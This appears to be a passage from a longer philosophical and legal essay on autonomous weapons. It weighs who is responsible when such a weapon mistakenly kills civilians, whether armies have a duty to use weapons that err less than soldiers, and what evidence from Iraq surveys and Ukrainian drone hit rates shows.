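The vehicle on the road had no reason to kill the passengers, because its software had mistaken the bus for something else. According to Opinio Juris' *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI* (2024), states and campaigners worry mainly about unintended harm of this kind, rather than the deliberate targeting of civilians. Sparrow's argument also fits this kind of case least well, since a distorted sensor reading is more like a stray shell than a decision. Whether anyone is responsible for such harm depends on which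 kind of responsibility we mean.

Moral blame requires some fault. The programmers are at fault if ordinary care would have exposed the error, and the officials who bought the vehicle are at fault if they cut its trials short. The officer is at fault if she used the vehicle in conditions outside its tested limits, or knew that buses used the road and took no precautions. If everyone took proper care, nobody is morally to blame for the deaths.

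The gap in criminal guilt is wider, because even a careless person may not have committed a war crime. Bo (2025) explains in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes involving attacks mostly require intent or knowledge. The officer intended to destroy troop carriers. She may not even have carried out the attack in the legal sense. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who doubts whether a strike caused by a system's failure counts as the act of the person who used it. When Bo wrote, no prosecutor had brought a case over a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so nobody can say with confidence how a court would decide.

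Command responsibility sets a lower bar, making a superior liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. As Scharf and Bazzy point out in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), "should have known" is a negligence standard. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine cannot commit a crime, and a gunner who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would not have committed one.

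Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt the doctrine by treating military AI as a "digital subordinate". They write mainly about software that recommends targets, but the idea could extend to the vehicle. A commander's duty to train her soldiers would become a duty to ensure that the system had been properly designed and tested, and her duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a way to stop it. Discipline would apply to the people behind the machine, including developers and procurement officers, whom they would count as commanders of a sort. This would close part of the gap if courts accepted it, but Scharf and Bazzy concede that it is hard to show what a commander should have known about an opaque system. In the bus case, nobody had seen the error before.

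Autonomous weapons affect the liability of the state least. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. The relatives could make a claim against the state without first finding a guilty person, although they might still have to show that its forces broke the law, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. Leveringhaus notes that the United States paid compensation for Robert Bales's rampage even though he had acted outside the chain of command. Such payments meet only part of Sparrow's demand, because a ministry can compensate a family without anyone having to explain the decision that led to the deaths.

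### Accidents without machines

A human gunner who is dazzled by the same low sun and honestly mistakes the bus for a troop carrier is not guilty of a war crime either. Bo's article is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons partly by using cases like this one. A soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile is not a criminal if it malfunctions and kills civilians, provided he had no reason to suspect a fault. Heller concludes that a responsibility gap should worry us only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

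*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the example of a bridge to explain when a gap in responsibility is acceptable. A bridge's designers must make it strong enough for certain loads and weather. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it when the marked limit was five, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses and kills people after rain expected once in 300 years, which a sensible society would not have paid to guard against, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level, and they think armed robots should have one too.

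Investigators may not be able to tell from one destroyed bus whether the weapon met such a standard. Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with the malaria drug mefloquine, which can cause hallucinations. If regulators accepted this side effect in one patient in a thousand, a single hallucinating patient would not show that the drug had failed. Regulators would have to count cases across many patients, and an army would likewise need a record of many missions. Simpson and Müller conclude that it matters most that the weapon spreads risk fairly, and that governments are responsible for setting and enforcing the standard.

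This argument is persuasive for bridges, whose users generally benefit from them. The passengers on the bus gained nothing from the vehicle, and nobody asked them to accept the risk. That makes a loose standard harder to justify, but the same is true of artillery.

Bo does not accept that honest mistakes in war are unavoidable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how air strikes go wrong. The analyst who estimates civilian deaths may feel that the commander pushed for a low figure, while the commander believes that the information was good. Each can point to a flaw elsewhere, and a failure of the whole organisation gets called a "mistake". AI adds developers, data labellers and testers to the chain of people involved. Bo is right that an existing gap in responsibility is a poor excuse for leaving a new one open. But her criticism also applies to air strikes planned entirely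 by people, so it supports reforming how armies investigate mistakes and assign responsibility, and does not show that autonomous weapons are uniquely wrong.

### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander is still responsible for something, even though she could not choose whether the vehicle would attack this particular bus. He says that a person controls an outcome if there is an order she could give and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. By that test, the commander controlled whether the vehicle went out, and with it the risk that it would destroy something it shouldn't. She did not control the destruction of the bus, since under a cloudier sky the same order would have left it unharmed.

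Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who operates a machine that picks one of two captives at random and kills him. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has evil intentions and the commander does not, Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The team's head may have made the right decision, but she still has to explain it, and perhaps apologise to those who suffered from it.

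So Himmelreich separates being answerable from being blameworthy. The commander in his example must answer for the risk even if she did nothing wrong. The passengers' relatives can then learn who sent the vehicle and why, which is much of what Sparrow said they were owed. She can explain the attack on the bus only by saying that a sensor failed, but an artillery officer whose shell went astray could say little more.

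Himmelreich's argument establishes less about blame. The outcome the commander controls is little more than the launch of the weapon, with whatever might follow. He leaves open when she would also be blameworthy, and how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the risk she took. He thinks she could foresee that the vehicle might hit an illegitimate target, since nobody thinks any weapon is perfect. That is enough to make her answerable, but a prosecutor would need to show much more than that she knew something might go wrong.

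### Keeping the captain responsible

Lukas Filler treats the whole problem as one of leadership. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a US Defense Department institute, he says that any gap in responsibility comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology. He points to the US Navy, which can remove a captain after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin when it happened, because she had delegated the watch but not the responsibility. In Filler's view, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon likewise keeps responsibility and delegates only the execution of the task.

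He divides the rest of the responsibility according to authority. Developers answer for design limitations they could foresee, operators for using the system sensibly in its setting, and states for the laws and institutions around it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, had already replied to Sparrow that the military chain of command provides a way to assign responsibility for such weapons. Filler worries most that leaders will use the machine as a "moral car wash", hiding behind confidence scores and technical approvals until a killing no longer feels like their decision.

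The naval example shows that an institution can hold someone to account without proving that she personally caused the harm. But a court should not imprison a captain without some fault of her own, whereas a navy can take away her ship because she accepted the post on those terms. Filler's division does not fully cover the bus case either. The developers could not foresee the error and the operators used the vehicle as instructed, so only the commander and the state are left to hold responsible.

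Filler would leave unused any weapon whose failures nobody can foresee. He holds that no one may ethically or legally use a system that people cannot reliably understand in the setting where it will operate, and that a simpler, more predictable weapon may be preferable to an advanced one. He would also require commanders to know what data a system learned from and how it tends to fail. These rules would prevent many cases like the bus, but not an error that thorough testing had missed.

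Another proposal is for someone senior to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. If a general had signed for the vehicle, it would hardly be unfair to make her resign over the bus. But her signature would not make her guilty of a crime, and a soldier whose superiors pressured him into signing could fairly object to being held responsible.

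### When blame runs downhill

Armies may close the gap in responsibility by blaming the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

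Elish's main examples come from civilian life. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made the damage worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. No instrument in the control room showed them directly how much cooling water was in a key tank. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish argues that the focus on the operators hid the role of the people who had designed and managed the system, but does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

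Suppose the army had given a corporal ten vehicles to watch, with a stop button and four seconds to press it. After the attack on the bus, investigators would identify him first. But if he had no real chance to stop the attack, blaming him would only shift the unfairness Sparrow describes from the officer to someone junior. Bo reports a similar pattern in aviation, where control shifted to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

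This weakens the reply to Sparrow that there will always be someone to blame. An army can blame someone after every accident and still have a responsibility gap if there is no one it can fairly blame.

### Beyond legal compliance

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz argues that much of this discussion has become too narrow. She objects that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on the legal requirements a system must meet, even though an act can be lawful and still be unethical. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people and regarding everyone affected by a use of force as a human being, not a data point. She wants us to ask whether what armies are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

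In the case of the bus, a legal review might find that the vehicle had passed its tests and that the officer had followed the rules. Schwarz would look further back and ask why the army wanted a weapon that could attack on that road without human approval, and whether having it made the army more willing to fight there. Answering these questions wouldn't establish whom a court should convict, but it would identify people who took part in the decision, such as ministers and planners, whom an inquiry into the sensor would miss.

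### Wrong in itself, or badly arranged?

Sparrow's argument depends on the claim that autonomous weapons typically leave nobody who can fairly answer for the deaths they cause. Whether that is true depends largely on how an army tests and uses them, so the argument doesn't show that the weapons are wrong in themselves. Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it, since some philosophers look instead at whether the target was liable to attack. That standard could justify shooting an enemy soldier, but it wouldn't justify killing the passengers on the bus.

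Greater unpredictability does not always widen the responsibility gap, either. If a weapon keeps learning after its trials and nobody can predict how it will behave, sending it near civilians is reckless, and whoever sends it is to blame for that. Simpson and Müller make the same point about Sparrow's example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted and armed children, and few people would say that the children's limited control over themselves reduced his responsibility for the killings. Moral blame is hardest to assign when a well-tested weapon, used with care, fails in a way nobody could have expected, but the same gap exists for cruise missiles.

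The argument does show that an army should not send out the vehicle unless it can say beforehand who approved the weapon's limits, who will answer for the decision to use it, and how investigators could reconstruct a failure. Those people must also have had enough information and authority to refuse. A commander can apply this test without knowing whether the vehicle makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

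Armies seem unlikely to accept such conditions. E-International Relations (2021) suggested that regulators can have autonomous weapons with only two of three qualities, effective, deployable and accountable, and expected governments to settle for the first two.

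## Would it be wrong to refuse a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do?

Suppose an army can say who approved an autonomous weapon's limits and who will answer for its use, and that the weapon kills fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do. If the army leaves it in storage, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. The duty-to-use position is about those people, and the argument for it has four steps:

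1. Anyone who uses force in war must limit wrongful harm as far as they reasonably can.
2. For some kinds of attack, an autonomous weapon would cause less wrongful harm than any other means available.
3. No objection to the weapon is weighty enough to justify the extra harm.
4. Therefore an army that carries out such an attack must use the weapon.

The conclusion is about how an army should attack and leaves open whether it should attack at all. Someone who thinks machine killing violates human dignity will reject the third step however few mistakes the weapon makes.

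People have argued before that accuracy can create an obligation. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, points out that Human Rights Watch had called for precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative, and thinks this contradicts its call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners could reply that a guided bomb only improves the aim, since a person still picks the target. That is a reason to reject the third step, but not to doubt the general duty to prefer whatever spares more civilians.

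### Why a machine might do better

Arkin gives six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* why robots may one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The most important is that a robot does not have to protect itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint who see a car speeding towards them may shoot before they know who is inside. A robot could let the car come closer, because if the car carried a bomb, the army might lose only a machine.

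Robots also need not feel anger. In a 2006 US military survey of troops in Iraq, about a tenth admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and the angriest were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. He also argues that robots could have better sensors, combine more sources of information before firing, and report abuses by the soldiers they work beside.

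The software Arkin designed blocks a weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies every relevant rule. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that a drone with this software would not have fired on its own at the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American forces attacked in October 2015. That assumes that someone had loaded the hospital's coordinates or that the drone's sensors could recognise a protective emblem. The article concedes that another army could reverse the setting so that the weapon fired when in doubt.

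Much of this argument also supports remote-controlled weapons. An operator in Nevada is in no danger from the car at the checkpoint, so he has no reason to fear it. Autonomy adds speed and removes the operator's anger. It may not remove stubborn assumptions, since a program trained on examples also interprets new scenes by what it learned earlier.

Filler objects that claims of machine superiority mistake "consistency for morality", because a machine can follow rules without understanding the situation. This is a fair criticism of Arkin and others who call robots more ethical than people. But the argument for a duty to use these weapons depends only on the weaker claim that fewer people would be wrongly killed.

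Arkin's conclusion was cautious. He wrote that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use robots if they outperform people. He expected them to outperform people in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He had in mind robots working alongside soldiers in wars between states, not in the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He also supported Heyns's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

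### Sparing one's own soldiers

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued, for a different reason, that militaries have a duty to use remotely flown drones. His principle of unnecessary risk is, roughly, that a state should not expose its soldiers to deadly danger when it does not have to. So if a drone can carry out a just mission about as well as a crewed aircraft, he argued, the military must send the drone. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his description of drones as one more step in "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

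The restriction to just missions matters because the duty to keep soldiers out of danger seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust goal (The Brooklyn Rail, 2016).

Strawser did not extend his principle to autonomous weapons because he held that the objections to them were strong enough to override it. Extending the principle is also difficult in practice because a pilot in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire. Replacing her with software removes almost no risk of death, although it could remove a good deal for an operator near the front.

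The philosopher Erich Riesen tries to overcome this difficulty in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. He argues that soldiers risk depression, post-traumatic stress and guilt as well as death, and that they also risk doing something for which they are truly to blame. He therefore extends Strawser's principle to psychological and moral risk. An autonomous weapon meets his threshold if it obeys the law of war as well as human-operated systems, such as drones, do on average. It does not have to do better, because the benefit goes to the operators it replaces.

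Riesen concludes that a state fighting a just war would be obliged to deploy a weapon that met this threshold. But in the abstract of his journal article, *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), he calls the obligation prima facie, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. He does not claim that using these weapons is right all things considered.

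If the crew and the machine kill equally many civilians by mistake, it seems reasonable to choose between them based on the crew's mental health. Riesen's argument about blame is weaker. He imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. One commander could decide, or a panel of eleven officers, ethicists and civilians could vote. Even if both were equally likely to decide correctly, he would prefer the panel, because he thinks it is worse for one person to bear a lot of blame than for many people to bear a little each. He compares blame to pain. If the badness of pain grew with the square of its intensity, one person suffering 100 units would count as 10,000, and 100 people suffering one unit each would count as only 100.

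Blame may not divide in this way. If a majority of the panel knowingly votes for an unjust killing, each of those who voted for it may be as guilty as a commander who ordered it alone. Riesen welcomes the prospect of responsibility moving from young soldiers to companies, governments and senior officers. But if each of those people feels only slightly responsible, they may take less care over the next weapon.

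Riesen's second argument is that robots could spare people on the other side. Because a robot has no life to lose, an army can send it to disarm or capture someone when soldiers would have to shoot. John Canning, an engineer, proposed a machine that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them, so that a frightened householder with a rifle would be disarmed rather than killed. Riesen admits that this argument applies equally to remotely controlled machines. It also weakens the case for lethal robots, since an army has less need for a robot to kill if the robot can risk waiting or disarming people.

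### Civilians, troops and victory

Soldiers and officials who argue for autonomous weapons usually add a third aim, winning. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets, keep troops out of danger, deter aggressors and improve the odds of victory. T. X. Hammes, writing for the Atlantic Council, finds it hard to imagine a more unethical decision than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win.

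David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, came to this view more recently. In 2014 he chaired a commission that concluded nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from his June 2026 talk, he says advances in AI have changed his mind. He now expects fewer errors from systems in which commanders set explicit weights for military gain and civilian harm, and the software logs how it applied them. He asks whether Europeans can in good conscience deny their forces such weapons when Russia and China have them.

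These writers combine a duty to spare civilians, a duty to protect one's own troops and a duty to win a just war. A single weapon might not serve all three. A robot that clears a village in place of a patrol protects the troops, but it may kill more villagers than the patrol would have. A robot that holds its fire whenever it is unsure spares the villagers, but its side may lose the village. A swarm of drones could win a battle while making as many mistakes per attack as human crews do.

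Hammes's article shows why it matters which duty an argument rests on. He accepts that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons during the American campaigns against individual militants, when analysts and lawyers had days or weeks to study each strike, and he would still refuse them in those conditions. He argues for using them in wars like the one in Ukraine, where armies fly hundreds of drones at a time and jam each other's radio links. The two cases differ mainly in the need to fight on a large scale. A supporter of Hammes could therefore justify using a machine that was no more accurate than a pilot, but could not claim to be doing so for the sake of civilians.

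The duties also differ in who has them. Both sides in a war must spare civilians, but an army that has invaded its neighbour without cause has no duty to win.

If protecting troops conflicts with protecting civilians, Simpson and Müller put civilians first. They would allow autonomous weapons only if the weapons put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and kept that risk as low as is technologically feasible. An army could then use robots to remove the risk to its own soldiers, but not by shifting it to civilians. Some philosophers disagree and would let soldiers reduce their own risk by putting enemy civilians at greater risk.

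Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why the total number of lives saved is not enough to justify a policy. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that about 40 will die. A policy cuts the risk for 19 million of them to 1 in 19 million but raises it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths fall from 40 to 11, but ten of the 11 are among the million whose risk went up. Without the policy, only about two of that million would have died, so they can fairly object that others became safer at their expense. If a weapon removed the risk to soldiers and also lowered it for civilians, the civilians would have no such complaint, even though the soldiers gained more.

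### Fewer deaths per strike, more strikes

A safer weapon can still lead to more deaths if an army uses it more often. Suppose human crews cause eight wrongful deaths in every 100 strikes and the machine causes five. Machine strikes are cheaper and need no crews, so the army may carry out more of them.

| Who attacks | Strikes | Wrongful deaths per 100 strikes | Total wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
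| Human crews | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Machine | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine | 160 | 5 | 8 |
| Machine | 200 | 5 | 10 |

If the army uses the machine for the same 100 strikes, three fewer people die. If it carries out 200, two more people die than before. The number of deaths stays the same at 160 strikes, because 160 times 0.05 is eight. Such an increase is plausible, since Hammes himself expects autonomy to "vastly increase" the number of drones an army can use at once.

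Whether the higher total makes the machine the wrong choice depends on what the added strikes achieve. If the army attacks trivial targets merely because it has become easy, the extra deaths have no good justification. But the army may have had another 100 targets that were worth attacking and too few crews to attack them. A supporter of the machine can then argue that the law judges proportionality attack by attack, and that a justified attack does not become wrong because the army can also carry out another one.

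Civilians who live where the strikes take place may see it differently. If there are 100,000 of them, their average risk of a wrongful death rises from 8 to 10 in 100,000. Simpson and Müller compare the risk that civilians face from all of an army's operations, so by their test the machine is acceptable at 100 strikes but not at 200. The army might still justify the added strikes as necessary to win, but it could no longer say that it had switched to the machine to protect these civilians.

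The total could also fall if the added strikes shortened the war, as Deptula expects faster attacks to do. Suppose human crews would fight for ten months and carry out 100 strikes a month, causing 80 wrongful deaths in total. At 200 strikes a month, the machine would cause ten a month, so it would cause fewer than 80 if the war ended in less than eight months. The added strikes might also replace artillery barrages that would have killed more people. An army that relies on either possibility needs evidence for it, because the enemy may respond to more strikes by launching more of its own.

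Easier attacks could also lead to more wars. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), studies suggest that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Riesen replies that the same worry applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that critics need to show why autonomous weapons are different. He is right that other technologies raise the same problem, but if having autonomous weapons leads a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided, the deaths in that war still count against acquiring them.

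Deaths per strike are the right measure for choosing a weapon if the army will carry out the attack anyway. The expected total number of deaths matters more when an army is deciding whether to buy ten thousand autonomous weapons. It can take both into account by using them for attacks it would otherwise have made with crews, and requiring a separate justification for each increase in the number of attacks.

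### Better than which soldier?

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* requires only that autonomous weapons perform better than the average soldier. That standard is convenient for a regulator, but a commander has to choose among the people and machines she has, which may be better or worse than average.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an average crew causes eight wrongful deaths in 100 strikes, or three if it has software that warns of possible mistakes. The best-trained crew causes four, and the machine by itself causes five. The machine does better than an average crew without the software, but the commander has no duty to use it if she can send the best crew or give an average one the software. If the best crew is busy elsewhere and jamming has cut off the other crews, the machine may become the best way to carry out the attack. So her duty can change within an afternoon,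 depending on what else is available.

The strongest alternative to full autonomy is often a human helped by machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. His platoon was twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

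Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants such systems to inform the soldier's decision, not make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close ground combat, he argues, a soldier has to judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he doubts that more data or computing power will enable a machine to do this. His own mistake doesn't establish that machines can't make such judgments, since well-trained people with good information also got it wrong, but it shows that a fair comparison should include soldiers with better tools.

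Sometimes the person and the machine have no time to work together, as in Omand's example of a warship with only seconds to respond to a swarm of drones.

Comparing soldiers with machines can make it easy to overlook that the commander can also hold her fire. If the strike can wait until morning, using the machine tonight may cause fewer wrongful deaths than using a crew, yet still more than waiting. But if the target is about to attack a village, waiting will also lead to deaths. Filler similarly writes that a commander who refuses a more discriminating system may get "dirty hands" by accepting harm she could have avoided.

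### One fault in every machine

A thousand drones with the same software might all make the same mistake at once, unlike soldiers. Filler describes a system that has learned from data on cities to treat certain behaviour as hostile. If that behaviour is ordinary civilian life in the countryside, the system will consistently misjudge it there.

Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and each mistaken strike kills one civilian. If each strike independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake, the expected number of deaths is five. It is also five if there is a 5% chance that all the drones share a fault that makes every strike a mistake, and otherwise no strike is a mistake. With independent errors, some civilians will almost certainly die, but the number will probably be close to five. When the risk is a shared fault, the most likely result is that nobody dies, but there is a 1 in 20 chance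 that 100 people do.

There are good reasons to fear the shared fault more, although someone who cares only about expected deaths would be indifferent between these cases. The drones may kill many people before anyone notices, and an enemy who discovers the fault can trigger it on purpose. The harm may also fall repeatedly on one group, such as farmers whose vehicles the software misidentifies as rocket launchers. Those farmers could object, like the million people in Lenman's example, that what made others safer had put them in greater danger.

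Engineers who find a shared fault can also correct it in every machine, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in every soldier. Simpson and Müller note that regulators license drugs by type, not one pill at a time. If regulators licensed weapons the same way, they could withdraw a whole model after a few suspicious deaths. Soldiers can share faults too, because bad intelligence or a brutal commander can lead a whole unit to make the same mistake.

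An army can limit the danger by introducing a weapon slowly, running different software on different drones, and grounding the fleet after an unexpected death until investigators have explained it. If it does none of these things, a lower average error rate is not enough to create a duty to use the weapon.

Lower error rates also matter only if the people who send the weapon want to spare civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) describes a Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three civilians. The drone's onboard AI had reportedly picked the target. Better software might have saved them if the AI misidentified the station as something military, but if its makers had trained it to find petrol stations, better software would only have made such attacks more reliable.

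### Does a duty to use imply a duty to develop?

Even if an army must use a better weapon it already owns, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone must invent one. Similarly, a hospital that already has a safer drug should give it to patients who need it, but whether a government should spend a billion pounds looking for such a drug depends on the chance of success and how else it could spend the money.

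Riesen thinks the reasons to use autonomous weapons are also reasons to develop them. He argues that there are strong reasons to spend "some time and money" on a technology that might greatly reduce the risks to soldiers, and that a ban now would give up large moral gains. Robert Work, vice-chairman of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made a related claim about reducing mistaken attacks, calling it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (quoted in The Swaddle's *The World Is Turning to AI Weapons to Reduce War Casualties*).

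Work's wording supports research better than it supports buying weapons. Arkin likewise complained that campaigners wanted a ban before research had shown whether robots could protect civilians better. Without this research, the second step of the argument for a duty to use these weapons may never get a fair test. But researchers can compare people and software in simulations and on test ranges without sending a weapon to war.

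Developing a weapon also carries risks that using a finished one does not. A programme may fail after years of spending, or produce a weapon that other states copy with fewer safeguards. A navy may develop a system for the open sea that an army later uses in a town. The same money might save more civilians if it paid for better training or for warning software that leaves the decision to a person. A duty to reduce wrongful harm would favour whichever option reduced it most for the money.

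Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that such weapons could comply with the law of war better than people do. But she was concerned about "the lack of investment and interest in control mechanisms" needed to achieve this. She thought strengthening legal reviews of new weapons would be the easiest step. Giving commanders a detailed, real-time picture of where civilians are, and testing what an attack would do to them, would be much harder and more expensive. An army that says it is developing autonomous weapons to save civilians but will not pay for this work is probably developing them for some other reason.

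## Can anyone show that an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes?

A duty to use an autonomous weapon exists only if the weapon causes less wrongful harm than the people who would otherwise carry out the attack. Checking this requires error rates for both people and machines in the same kind of fighting. The human rate is nearly as hard to find as the machine's.

### The human record

People who expect machines to behave better than soldiers often cite a 2006 survey in which about a tenth of US troops in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property. The US Army Surgeon General's office surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines anonymously that August and September, adding questions about battlefield ethics to a survey that had previously dealt with mental health. According to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, only 47% of soldiers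 and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* took comfort from the results, saying that troops who had seen friends die were angry but "they're not acting on those thoughts". That is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who said they had mistreated someone or damaged property.

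*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* describes the number of war crimes that troops admitted to as staggering, and identifies the survey as Arkin's main evidence about how soldiers behave. But the 10% figure is of little use for judging a weapon. It includes kicks and broken property, while a comparison with a drone requires knowing how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. It is also a share of people, so a Marine who hit one man during a whole tour counts the same as one who hit somebody every week. If a machine attacked the wrong target in 1% of its strikes, nobody could tell from this survey whether it did better or worse than the Marines.

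Well over a hundred people admitted to misconduct in self-reports, and the true number was probably higher, since some will have kept quiet even in an anonymous survey. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct rose with stress, and that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant. This fits Arkin's argument that a machine without anger would behave better. Later research on American soldiers complicates that argument. The amount of combat they had seen predicted misconduct best, and post-traumatic stress no longer made a significant difference once researchers allowed for combat.

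The same research showed that soldiers' conduct can improve. After unit leaders gave their soldiers ethics training, the share who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and soldiers who have just had ethics training may be less willing to admit misconduct. Still, a machine that behaved better than these soldiers did before the training might behave worse than they did afterwards.

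Incident files give more direct evidence about mistaken killing. Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation that works largely for the US military, have studied civilian deaths in US operations. They distinguish misidentification, in which troops deliberately attack a civilian they have taken for a fighter, from collateral harm, in which troops attack a real target and kill someone nearby. The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 was a misidentification. According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, it killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. A more accurate missile would not have saved him, because the missile hit the target its operators had chosen.

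Files like these can show how a mistake happened, but not how often such mistakes happen. They leave out the times when a crew watched a man load his car and correctly let him drive away, so nobody knows what share of decisions were mistakes. They also leave out deaths that the military never heard about or never acknowledged causing. Fewer people now compile the files. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

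### What a hit rate measures

The most useful numbers on machines come from Ukraine, where pilots steer small explosive drones by watching video from the drone's camera. With many of these drones, the pilot now finds a target and locks on to it, and software flies the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% for manually flown drones and around 70 to 80% for those with autonomous guidance.

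Highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50% of the time, so the software's advantage over them is much smaller than its advantage over the average pilot. CSIS also reports that units using the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which roughly fits the success rates. If each drone hits 15% of the time, a unit needs between six and seven per target on average, and at 75% it needs one or two.

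These estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the software, and nobody assigned the two kinds of drone to missions at random. Units with the better equipment may also have better crews or easier targets. But the direction of the result is easy to believe, because the software removes known causes of failure. A pilot may lose the video when the drone drops behind a hill, or see a moving truck where it was two or three seconds earlier.

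The technology has also spread since CSIS did its interviews. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team in early 2025, disillusioned by how easily jamming defeated its aircraft. AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale later that year, and longer-range ones in 2026.

All these figures measure whether a drone reached its target, so a drone that accurately struck an ambulance would count as a hit. In Ukraine, a person usually chooses the target before the software takes over. The best evidence that machines outperform people therefore concerns semi-autonomous weapons, which supporters of all three positions can accept.

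Nobody can calculate civilian deaths from a success rate, either. When a manually flown drone fails, it may come down in an empty field or on somebody's house. Raising the success rate from 15 to 75% should mean fewer stray explosions for each target destroyed, but when the pilot has picked the wrong vehicle, it also makes the people inside far more likely to die.

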